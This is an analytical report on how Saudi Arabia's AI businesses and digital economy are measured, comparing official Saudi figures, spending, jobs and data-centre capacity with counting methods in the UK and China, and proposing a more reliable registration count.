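GASTAT's *Methodology and Quality Report for the Digital Economy Statistics 2024* (2025) defines the digital economy very broadly, as all economic activity that relies on digital inputs or benefits significantly from them. Argaam's *Digital economy accounts for 15.6% of Saudi GDP in 2023* (2025) describes the three levels into which GASTAT divides this activity.

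| Level | Who belongs to it | Share of GDP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Producers of information and communications technology (ICT) | 2.7% |
| Narrow | Businesses that rely on digital inputs | 2.4% |
| Broad | Businesses that use digital technology to improve their products significantly | 10.9% |

The broad level accounts for about two-thirds of the total. It includes technology used in farming and health care, so a hospital that moves its records online can add to the digital economy without buying any AI.

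Most AI suppliers would belong to the core. PwC's *Saudi Economy Watch 2025* (2025) puts the whole economy at 4.7 trillion riyals in 2024, which makes the core worth about 127 billion riyals. The core also includes phone networks and hardware, and GASTAT's headline figures do not separate AI from the rest.

Sector revenue is a slightly closer measure of this activity. The ICT sector had operating revenue of 249.8 billion riyals in 2024, about 6% more than the 236.4 billion reported in Finance Middle East's *Saudi Arabia’s digital economy reaches 15.6% of GDP in 2023*. Telecoms brought in 133.9 billion of the 2024 total and computer programming 31.1 billion. Since the AI code falls under computer programming, 31.1 billion is a rough upper limit on what businesses that mainly sell AI software and services earned that year.

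Revenue statistics miss some AI work because GASTAT counts all of a business's revenue under the activity that earns it the most. Suppose a laptop shop makes 900,000 riyals from laptops and 100,000 from AI tools. GASTAT would count the full million as retail, while the commercial register would probably count the shop as an AI business.

### The rise from 297 billion to 522 billion riyals

*How Saudi Arabia became a global AI economy player* (Arab News, August 2026) reported that the digital economy had grown 75%, from 297 billion riyals in 2017 to 522 billion "last year". The figures come from *How did Saudi Arabia become a global player in the AI economy?* (2026), an analysis by Arab News' sister paper Al-Eqtisadiah, which cites a report by Ocean X.

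The 522 billion figure is for 2025. Both articles say the growth took eight years, and *Saudi digital economy hits SAR 495 bn in 2024* (Gad, 2025) gives a lower figure for 2024.

Saudi Arabia's digital economy grew from 297 billion riyals in 2017 to 522 billion in 2025, a compound rate of about 7.3% a year. That is less than a quarter of the 31% growth in AI registrations. At 31% a year, the digital economy would have reached about 2.6 trillion riyals by 2025, more than half of the Saudi economy.

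However, 522 billion riyals doesn't match the official share of GDP, because 16 per cent of 4.7 trillion is about 750 billion. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) gives almost that amount, 745.9 billion for 2025. But in July 2026 its minister, Abdullah Alswaha, put the digital economy at $139 billion, or about 522 billion riyals (MCIT's *Communications Minister at LEAP East*, 2026).

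The two figures must come from different series. If the lower one is 16% of GDP, GDP would be about 3.3 trillion riyals, so the figure may use older GDP estimates or an earlier year's prices. GASTAT's survey began in 2022, so it can't be the source of the 2017 figure.

Comparing 745.9 billion with the 297 billion for 2017 would mix the two series and give growth of about 12% a year, still well below the 31% rise in registrations.

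The digital economy may not have grown faster than the rest of the economy in 2025. *Saudi digital economy contributes 16% to GDP, ICT market hits $53bn* (Gad, 2026) cites the Vision 2030 annual report, which puts the digital economy at 15.8% of GDP, slightly below GASTAT's 16.0% for 2024. The difference is small enough that a change in method or a later revision to GDP could explain it.

The next table compares 2025 growth across several measures. The market and job figures are from MCIT, though the IT market rate is an estimate from its totals. The figure for all businesses is from GASTAT (2026).

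| Measure | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI registrations | 35% |
| IT market | about 14% |
| IT and communications market combined | 10.5% |
| ICT jobs | 8% |
| Digital economy (495 to 522 billion riyals) | 5% |
| Revenue of all businesses | 2.3% |

AI registrations grew more than twice as fast as the IT market, the closest of these measures to AI. AI is too small a part of the IT market to have much effect on the total, so AI revenue could still have grown quickly.

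### How much does Saudi Arabia spend on AI?

The International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia Country Commercial Guide* forecasts spending of more than $800 million for 2025 and $2.1 billion by 2027. It gives a growth rate of 40% a year, but its two forecasts imply about 60%, so the 40% probably covers a longer period. Actual spending may have been quite different.

If AI registrants had received the full $800 million, they would have taken in an average of about 153,000 riyals ($41,000) for each of the 19,638 registrations in force at the end of 2025. That is less than half the sales at which a business must register for value-added tax. The true average is probably much lower, because part of the money goes to foreign suppliers of chips, cloud services and models.

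The average looks more plausible if only 3,000 to 9,000 of the registered businesses do AI work, as estimated earlier. In that case, 3 billion riyals would average 330,000 to 1 million riyals a year per business, enough to support a consultant or a very small firm.

Investment figures are larger but harder to interpret. MCIT reports more than 24 billion riyals of "AI and technology investments" in 2025. The Arabic edition of MCIT's report (2026) links this money to agreements with the United States on technology, AI and data. The English edition puts all IT sector investment at 21.7 billion, which is less than the AI and technology figure, though that should be the narrower category. The 24 billion may include money that companies have committed to spend over several years. Neither figure shows how much went to AI alone.

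### Jobs and exports

Saudi Arabia had just over 17,000 employees in data and AI in 2025, according to MCIT, and 19,638 AI registrations. That is less than one employee per registration even if all of them worked for AI registrants, and many must work elsewhere, since banks, ministries and telecoms companies also hire data analysts.

This is some of the best evidence that most AI registrations represent little employment. It is weaker evidence about whether the registered businesses do any work, because an owner who works alone may not count as an employee. It is also unclear which occupations MCIT includes.

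News reports often use larger job figures that cover the whole technology sector. MCIT counted 411,000 ICT jobs at the end of 2025, up from 380,000. Al-Eqtisadiah's August analysis gives 426,000 workers in "technology and AI" by the end of March 2026, which appears to be a later count of the same group. The 17,000 data and AI employees would be about 4% of that total.

Official trade figures are a poor measure of AI activity. GASTAT reports that exports and re-exports of ICT goods more than doubled in 2024, from 11.8 billion to 25.8 billion riyals. Those are physical goods, and re-exports are products that Saudi Arabia imported and then sold abroad. The total would not include an AI subscription that a Riyadh firm sold to a customer in Kuwait.

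Imports of ICT goods were much higher, at 67.9 billion riyals, up 23.5%. Building data centres will probably increase imports further, because the chips and servers come mainly from abroad. Some of Saudi Arabia's spending on AI therefore adds to other countries' output.

### Use by the public and by businesses

Public use of AI is growing faster than the number of AI registrations. In 2025, 45.2% of Saudi internet users used AI tools, more than double the share a year earlier, according to a survey by the communications regulator reported in Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026). Use was highest among people in their twenties, at 55.7%, and lowest among those aged 60 to 74, at 14.8%.

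The share of businesses using AI grew by about 20% in the same year, to 33.1%. AI use by businesses therefore grew more slowly than registrations, while use by the public grew faster.

*Saudi banks accelerate AI adoption as cyber risks mount* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that 67% of financial institutions expect to deploy AI at full scale within 12 months. So far, significant use has mainly been in support functions. The 67% is the institutions' own forecast, and such plans often slip.

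MCIT also reports that its programmes helped more than 200 public and private organisations adopt AI and other new technologies. It counts 58 AI applications developed in the kingdom and eight language models customised for local use. These figures are better evidence of AI work than registrations are, but they don't measure sales.

Strong demand for AI should help Saudi AI businesses, but they may receive only a small part of the money spent on it. Students who use free chatbots don't spend anything, and ChatGPT subscriptions bought by companies go to an American firm.

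### Where the money is concentrated

Telecoms accounted for 54% of the ICT sector's revenue in 2024 and 55% of its spending on employees. Al-Eqtisadiah's November overview cites the sector's revenue as a sign of real economic activity around the growing registrations. Because so much of that revenue comes from telecoms, it is weak evidence that thousands of new AI businesses are earning money.

The IT market is also fairly concentrated. MCIT reports that listed technology companies had revenue of 23.3 billion riyals by the end of the third quarter of 2025. If that covers nine months, they were on course for about 31 billion in the full year, or 27% of the 115.4 billion IT market. There were only 25 of these companies at the end of the year. Their share of the domestic market could be smaller, since some of their revenue may have come from abroad.

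Venture capital also reaches few businesses. Investors put about 6.4 billion riyals into Saudi start-ups in 2025 through 257 deals, an average of 25 million each. Even if every deal had gone to a different AI registrant, which is very unlikely, only 1.3% of AI registrants would have received funding.

Infrastructure deals are larger still. Humain, the state-backed AI company, has an 11 billion riyal partnership with the American investment firm Blackstone, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026). If each of the 5,847 AI registrations added in the year to September had brought in 100,000 riyals of investment (an invented figure), the total would have been about 585 million riyals, or 5% of that partnership.

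The number of AI registrations can change without a similar change in investment. Humain may hold just one registration, so if it closed, the count could fall by one while the country lost a large part of its AI investment. A thousand new consultants would raise the count by 4% with almost no change in investment. The count might also leave out some of the companies that spend the most, because a data centre operator could register under hosting instead of AI.

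### Data centres and advanced chips

Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts (MW) of operating data centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Capacity in megawatts measures the power available to the computers. MCIT says investment of more than 56.2 billion riyals in data centres and digital infrastructure supported this growth.

The plans are much larger than what exists. The table separates working capacity from agreements and plans.

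| Project or target | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in operation, first quarter of 2026 | 467 MW | Built |
| Humain's partnership with Blackstone | 11 billion riyals | Committed, amount spent unclear |
| Investment linked to the 2025 US agreements | over 24 billion riyals | Committed, amount spent unclear |
| Data centre with the chip company Nvidia | 500 MW | Announced in 2025 |
| National capacity by 2030 | 3,000 MW | Planned |
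| National capacity by 2034 | 6,900 MW | Planned |

The minister said the country was "building" 6,900 MW, but less than 7% of that was in operation in early 2026. To reach 3,000 MW by the end of 2030, Saudi Arabia would have to add more than 500 MW a year, which is more than it had built in total by early 2026.

MCIT gives 467 MW as the total data centre capacity already in operation in Saudi Arabia. That total includes capacity used for storing files, processing payments and running ordinary websites, as well as for AI. Al-Eqtisadiah's August article instead describes the 467 MW as AI capacity that the country will have by the end of 2026. MCIT's description seems more reliable, since its total for the end of 2025 was already 440.3 MW.

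Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, so the government bears much of the financial risk. Saudi Gazette reported in July 2025 that Saudi Arabia had also formed alliances with the chip companies AMD and Qualcomm and with Amazon's cloud business. Among other foreign cloud companies, Oracle, Google and Alibaba already operate in the kingdom, and People Matters, a business publication, reported in August 2026 that Microsoft planned to launch its Azure cloud there at the LEAP technology conference.

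US export controls could slow these plans, because American companies design most advanced chips and need government approval to export them to Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain's data centres would use several hundred thousand of its chips over five years. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That covered only a small part of the planned total, though the department may have approved more since.

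The Ministry of Commerce adopted an Nvidia B300 system from Humain in July 2026, so some advanced chips are already in use or close to it. But to earn revenue from the chips it has approval to buy, Humain must also pay for them, install them in a building with enough power, and find customers.

More data centres could eventually help small AI businesses, for example by letting a health-care start-up run models without sending patient records abroad. But many small firms can already rent foreign models online, so a lack of local computing power probably doesn't stop most of them from growing.

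### Are registrations an early indicator?

On 4 November 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah called registrations an early indicator and cautioned that revenue and value added might not rise as much. It argued that the economic value would depend on how many registered businesses start operating, earn revenue and create jobs.

A new business normally has to register before it can sell anything, so registrations may predict revenue, but only if a fairly steady share of them become working businesses. If that share falls, registrations can rise sharply while the number of working businesses hardly changes.

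Two existing sets of figures allow a rough test. AI registrations grew by more than 40% in both 2023 and 2024, so any effect on sales might have appeared by 2025. The IT market grew about 14% that year, compared with an average of 13% a year from 2017 to 2024. (The starting figure, 43.3 billion riyals, is from MCIT's *Vision 2030 Achievements*.)

The IT market's growth rate rose only from 13% to 14%, but even an AI boom might not have raised it much more. A 40% rise in AI spending from 3 billion riyals would have added only about one percentage point. The increase therefore fits an AI boom, but it could just as easily be chance.

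Road freight is a useful comparison because its output has a physical measure. Road freight registrations rose 52% in the year to September 2026, while the weight of freight crossing Saudi Arabia's land borders rose only 4.4% in 2025, according to GASTAT. The border figure excludes deliveries within the country and covers an earlier period, so 2026 may show faster growth. Still, freight traffic seems very unlikely to grow anywhere near 52%.

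### What would confirm it?

GASTAT's digital economy results for 2025 will help a little. They may appear around the end of 2026, since the methodology for the 2024 results is dated 30 December 2025. Faster growth in computer programming revenue would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how much came from AI, because GASTAT designs its sample around four-digit activity codes and the AI code has six digits.

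The government could test this better by checking how many of the businesses that registered for AI in 2023 had revenue two years later, then doing the same for those that registered in 2024 and 2025.

The amount of economic activity depends partly on the share of registered businesses that earn money from AI. The AI count rose by about 3,100 in 2023 and by 5,847 in the year to September 2026. If, hypothetically, 40% of the first group and 25% of the second did so, that would be about 1,240 and 1,460 businesses. The second increase in registrations was 89% larger than the first, but it would have produced only 18% more businesses earning money from AI.

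If the share of registrants that earn revenue stayed near 40%, the latest increase would lead to about 2,300 earning businesses, and the registration count would be a good early indicator of how many AI businesses there will be. It would still be a poor guide to total AI revenue, which could depend mostly on Humain and a few other large companies. The government would need to publish the median revenue of AI registrants as well as the total, because one very large company could make the total high even if thousands of businesses had no sales.

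## How do other countries count AI businesses?

The UK government counted 5,862 AI companies in 2024, and a Chinese state research institute counted just over 6,600 in China in June 2026. Both counts leave out most businesses that merely list AI as an activity, so they are not directly comparable with Saudi Arabia's 24,693 AI registrations. The most comparable count is probably a Chinese company database's 1.67 million "AI-related" companies.

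### The United Kingdom counts sellers of AI

The UK's official list of industry codes has no code for AI, so the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) used language models to search websites, news, social media and official sources for companies that sell AI products or services. It then matched those companies to the official company register and to their accounts. The *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes these methods as experimental.

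Two kinds of company qualify. "Dedicated" companies earn most of their money from their own AI product or service, while "diversified" companies sell AI as part of a wider business. Companies that only use AI, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, don't qualify. The researchers admit that this distinction has become harder to make, since many companies now build products on someone else's model.

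Under these rules, the laptop shop in Riyadh would count only if its website or other public material showed that it sold AI services. Adding AI to its registration would make no difference. But the researchers would probably miss the former bank analyst in Jeddah if the analyst had no website.

The researchers also estimated that AI companies had £23.9 billion in AI revenue and 86,139 employees in 2024. For diversified companies, they estimated how many employees work on AI and assigned revenue in proportion, so if 5% of a firm's staff work on AI, about 5% of its revenue counts as AI revenue.

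The British count rose 58% in 2024, from 3,713 companies to 5,862, but new start-ups explain only part of the increase. Founders set up about 650 AI companies in 2023, a record year, and even two such years would account for only about 1,300 of the 2,149 added. Many of the others must be older companies that had started to sell AI or to describe their products as AI, or that the researchers found through better web data. The researchers had also tightened their criteria, but the count still rose this much because so many businesses now mention AI on their websites.

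The number of companies that specialise in AI rose 49% from 2023 to 2024, but their combined revenue rose only 9%. A rising count can therefore be a poor guide to sales, even when researchers check what each company does.

The British list also loses companies quickly. Of the 3,170 companies on it in 2022, 2,116 were still there in 2024, a loss of about 18% a year. Some had closed and others may no longer have met the criteria. Registrations of all kinds leave the Saudi register at about half that rate.

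Britain's Office for National Statistics explains in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, revised in September 2026, that its standard data are not detailed enough to isolate AI's effect on the economy. It plans a separate account for AI, starting from the product categories most relevant to AI. Counting AI businesses is much easier in Saudi Arabia because it has an activity code for AI.

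### China has counts of 6,600 and 1.67 million

The narrow Chinese count comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) gives CAICT's figure of more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026. It is unclear how CAICT decides which companies count as AI companies.

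CAICT's figure was just over 5,100 in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). That would mean growth of about 29% in eleven months, close to the Saudi rate. But the institute's figures for September 2025 conflict:

- Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) gives more than 5,300.
- Tong (2026), in *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says*, gives 6,003.

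Growth from then to June 2026 was 25% if the first figure is right and 10% if the second is. The second fits better with the industry minister's figure of more than 6,200 for 2025, reported in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The Beijing government's *2026 Forbes China AI Tech Enterprise Top 50 Selection* (2026) gives only 4,800 for the same year and values the core industry at 680 billion yuan, little more than half the minister's figure, so its data are probably out of date.

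The broad count comes from Qichacha, a commercial database of Chinese companies. Digital Watch's *China sees surge in new AI companies* reports that Qichacha listed 1.67 million AI-related companies, apparently in mid-2024, 237,000 of them new that half-year. A total this large probably comes from searching company names and registered lines of business for AI-related words.

China's market regulator instead publishes the number of new companies. It counted 55,000 in generative AI in the first half of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). That is more than eight times CAICT's total for all AI companies, old and new.

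The regulator's other figures suggest that its categories are very loose. Internet Info Agency's *SAMR* (2026) reports that 116,000 new businesses entered humanoid robotics in the same six months. China can't have gained that many makers of humanoid robots in half a year, so most of these businesses must supply parts, sell or rent robots, or only hope to work in the field.

Shanghai uses a much stricter count, which includes only AI enterprises "above designated size", a Chinese statistical term for businesses with revenue over a set threshold. Outlook Weekly, a state news magazine, reports that the city had 394 of them in 2025, with a combined output of more than 637 billion yuan, an average of about 1.6 billion yuan ($230 million) each. This method is good for measuring large producers, but it would leave out almost every small business on the Saudi register.

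### Counts that cover many countries

Worldwide, CAICT counted 37,664 AI companies in September 2025, according to Tong. The United States had the most, with 13,725. If every Saudi AI registration at that time had met CAICT's definition of an AI company, Saudi Arabia would have had 18,846, equal to half of CAICT's worldwide count.

The United Kingdom, India and Canada complete the ranking's top five, so each must have had at least as many AI companies as Saudi Arabia. There were 17,936 companies outside the United States and China, so Saudi Arabia can have had at most a quarter of those, about 4,480. The true figure is probably far lower, since that limit assumes there were none in Germany, France, Japan, Israel or anywhere else.

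Some counts include only companies that have received enough funding. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), the AI Index, an annual report on the field, identifies AI companies by searching their descriptions and websites, then counts those that received more than $1.5 million. Saudi start-ups of all kinds made only 257 venture capital deals in 2025, so this kind of count would be unlikely to exceed 1% of the number of Saudi AI registrations.

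### Can a foreign ratio correct the Saudi figure?

China's broad count, Qichacha's 1.67 million, is about 330 times the narrow count of 5,100 that CAICT gave in July 2025. The dates are about a year apart, but this makes little difference to such a large ratio. Dividing Saudi Arabia's 24,693 by the same ratio would give only about 75 AI companies.

In the United Kingdom, Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* (2025) counts more than 2,300 AI companies with venture capital backing. The UK government's count of 5,862 is about 2.5 times as high. Dividing the Saudi count by 2.5 gives about 9,900.

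Neither ratio can be applied to Saudi Arabia, because each depends on the two definitions behind it. The British researchers removed companies that don't sell AI before anyone calculated the ratio, but nobody has done this for the Saudi count. The Chinese ratio starts from a count that is probably looser than the Saudi one, because a Saudi business must list one particular activity, and data science and robotics have separate codes.

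The narrow counts also exclude different businesses. The analyst in Jeddah does AI work but has no venture capital, and probably wouldn't be on CAICT's list either. An estimate of 75 might be reasonable for established AI companies, given that the Saudi AI agency has issued just over 50 product certificates, but it would be far too low for everyone who does paid AI work.

### Which comparisons are fair?

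The next table compares the main counts. The population column uses rounded figures of 35 million people for Saudi Arabia, 69 million for the United Kingdom, 340 million for the United States and 1.4 billion for China.

| Count | What qualifies a business | Latest figure | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Qichacha | Some link to AI, probably in company records | 1.67 million (apparently mid-2024) | 119 |
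| **Saudi AI registrations** | **Lists AI as an activity** | **24,693 (September 2026)** | **71** |
| Saudi businesses doing AI work (rough estimate) | Customers pay it for AI work | 3,000 to 9,000 | 9 to 26 |
| United Kingdom, government study | Sells AI products or services | 5,862 (2024) | 8.5 |
| United States, CAICT | Unclear | 13,725 (September 2025) | 4 |
| China, CAICT | Unclear | over 6,600 (June 2026) | 0.5 |

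Saudi Arabia has about eight times as many AI registrations per person as the United Kingdom has AI companies with employees, but these counts do not show that it has eight times as many AI businesses. Part of the gap comes from the size of the Saudi register, which has about 5.5 registrations for every 100 people, while the United Kingdom has about 2.1 businesses with employees for every 100 people. Saudi Arabia would therefore have more than twice as many AI registrations per person even if AI made up the same share of both totals. The rest of the gap arises because AI makes up 1.3% of the Saudi register and only 0.4% of British employers, but the British companies had to show that they sold AI to be counted.

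Cybersecurity has a similar gap. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counts 2,603 companies, with revenue of £14.7 billion, while Saudi Arabia has 11,274 cybersecurity registrations. Saudi Arabia is unlikely to have four times as many cybersecurity companies as Britain, so its register probably gives high counts for technology activities in general.

The fairest comparison of the number of AI businesses is between the British count and the estimate that 3,000 to 9,000 registered Saudi businesses do AI work, because both are meant to count sellers of AI. On those figures, Saudi Arabia has one to three times as many AI businesses per person as Britain. But the British figure is old. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* series now runs to 2025, and another year of growth would narrow the gap.

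British revenue data offer a rough check on the Saudi estimate. Dedicated AI companies in Britain with fewer than ten employees had average revenue of about £125,000 in 2024, or roughly 600,000 riyals. At that average, the 3 billion riyals forecast for Saudi AI spending in 2025 could support about 5,000 businesses, which is within the estimated range. The number would be lower if much of the money went to large companies or foreign suppliers, as it probably did.

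Growth rates are easier to compare than levels, because a method that consistently overcounts businesses can still give the right growth rate. From 2022 to 2024, the British count rose 85% and the Saudi count roughly doubled. In China, the 237,000 new companies counted by Qichacha added about 17% to the total in six months, or about a third a year, before subtracting closures. The Saudi growth rate therefore looks fairly ordinary by international standards.

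China's market regulator reported a 28% rise in the number of new companies, while the Saudi 31% is growth in the total number, so the two figures are not comparable. For a fair comparison, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce would have to publish how many new AI registrations it issued in the first half of 2025 and of 2026.

The foreign data also help test whether cheap AI tools caused Saudi growth to speed up in 2023. British founders set up a record number of AI companies that year, as we would expect if the cause was worldwide. But the total number of British AI companies grew only 17% in 2023 and jumped the following year. Some of that delay is probably due to the method, since the researchers can't find a new company until it has a website or published accounts.

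### A better Saudi count

The ministry already has most of what it needs for a more useful count. It could keep the quarterly registration figure and publish a checked count once a year, in four steps:

1. **Count each business once.** The ministry would combine subsidiary registrations with the main one, using the owner's identifying number.
2. **Ask for the main activity.** Owners already confirm their data every year. One extra question could ask which activity earned the most money in the past year.
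3. **Look for staff or revenue.** The ministry could match registrations with social insurance and value-added tax records. Owners too small for either could declare their sales in the yearly confirmation.
4. **Check a sample by hand.** Reviewers would look at each sampled business's website, products and a recent invoice to decide whether it sells AI.

The headline figure should include only businesses whose main activity is AI and that have staff or revenue. But the ministry should publish a second figure for businesses that sell AI as a sideline. In the United Kingdom, diversified companies make up 44% of AI companies but earn 79% of AI revenue, so counting only specialists would leave out many of the largest suppliers.

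The hand-checked sample would make it possible to estimate how many registrants in these groups sell AI. In the following example, which uses invented group sizes and check results, reviewers check 200 businesses from each group.

| Group | AI registrations | Share found to sell AI | Estimated sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the main activity, with staff or revenue | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 |
| AI is a sideline, with staff or revenue | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
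| No sign of staff or revenue | 9,693 | 5% | about 485 |
| Total | 24,693 | 26% | about 6,485 |

With samples of this size, the total would have a margin of error of about 700. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sideline group, so the ministry could improve the estimate most by checking more of those businesses. Two reviewers should judge some of the same businesses independently, since the British researchers found it hard to distinguish businesses that sell AI from those that only use it.

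A second sample should come from businesses that don't list AI, because a sample of those that do would miss AI suppliers registered only under related activities. The ministry could start with other programming activities, such as robotics and data science, where it is most likely to find them.

The method also has to stay the same from year to year, or the growth rate will mean little. If the ministry changes the definition, it should count one year under both the old and new definitions. CAICT's two figures for September 2025 differ by 13%, enough to make a year of no growth look like one of fairly fast growth.
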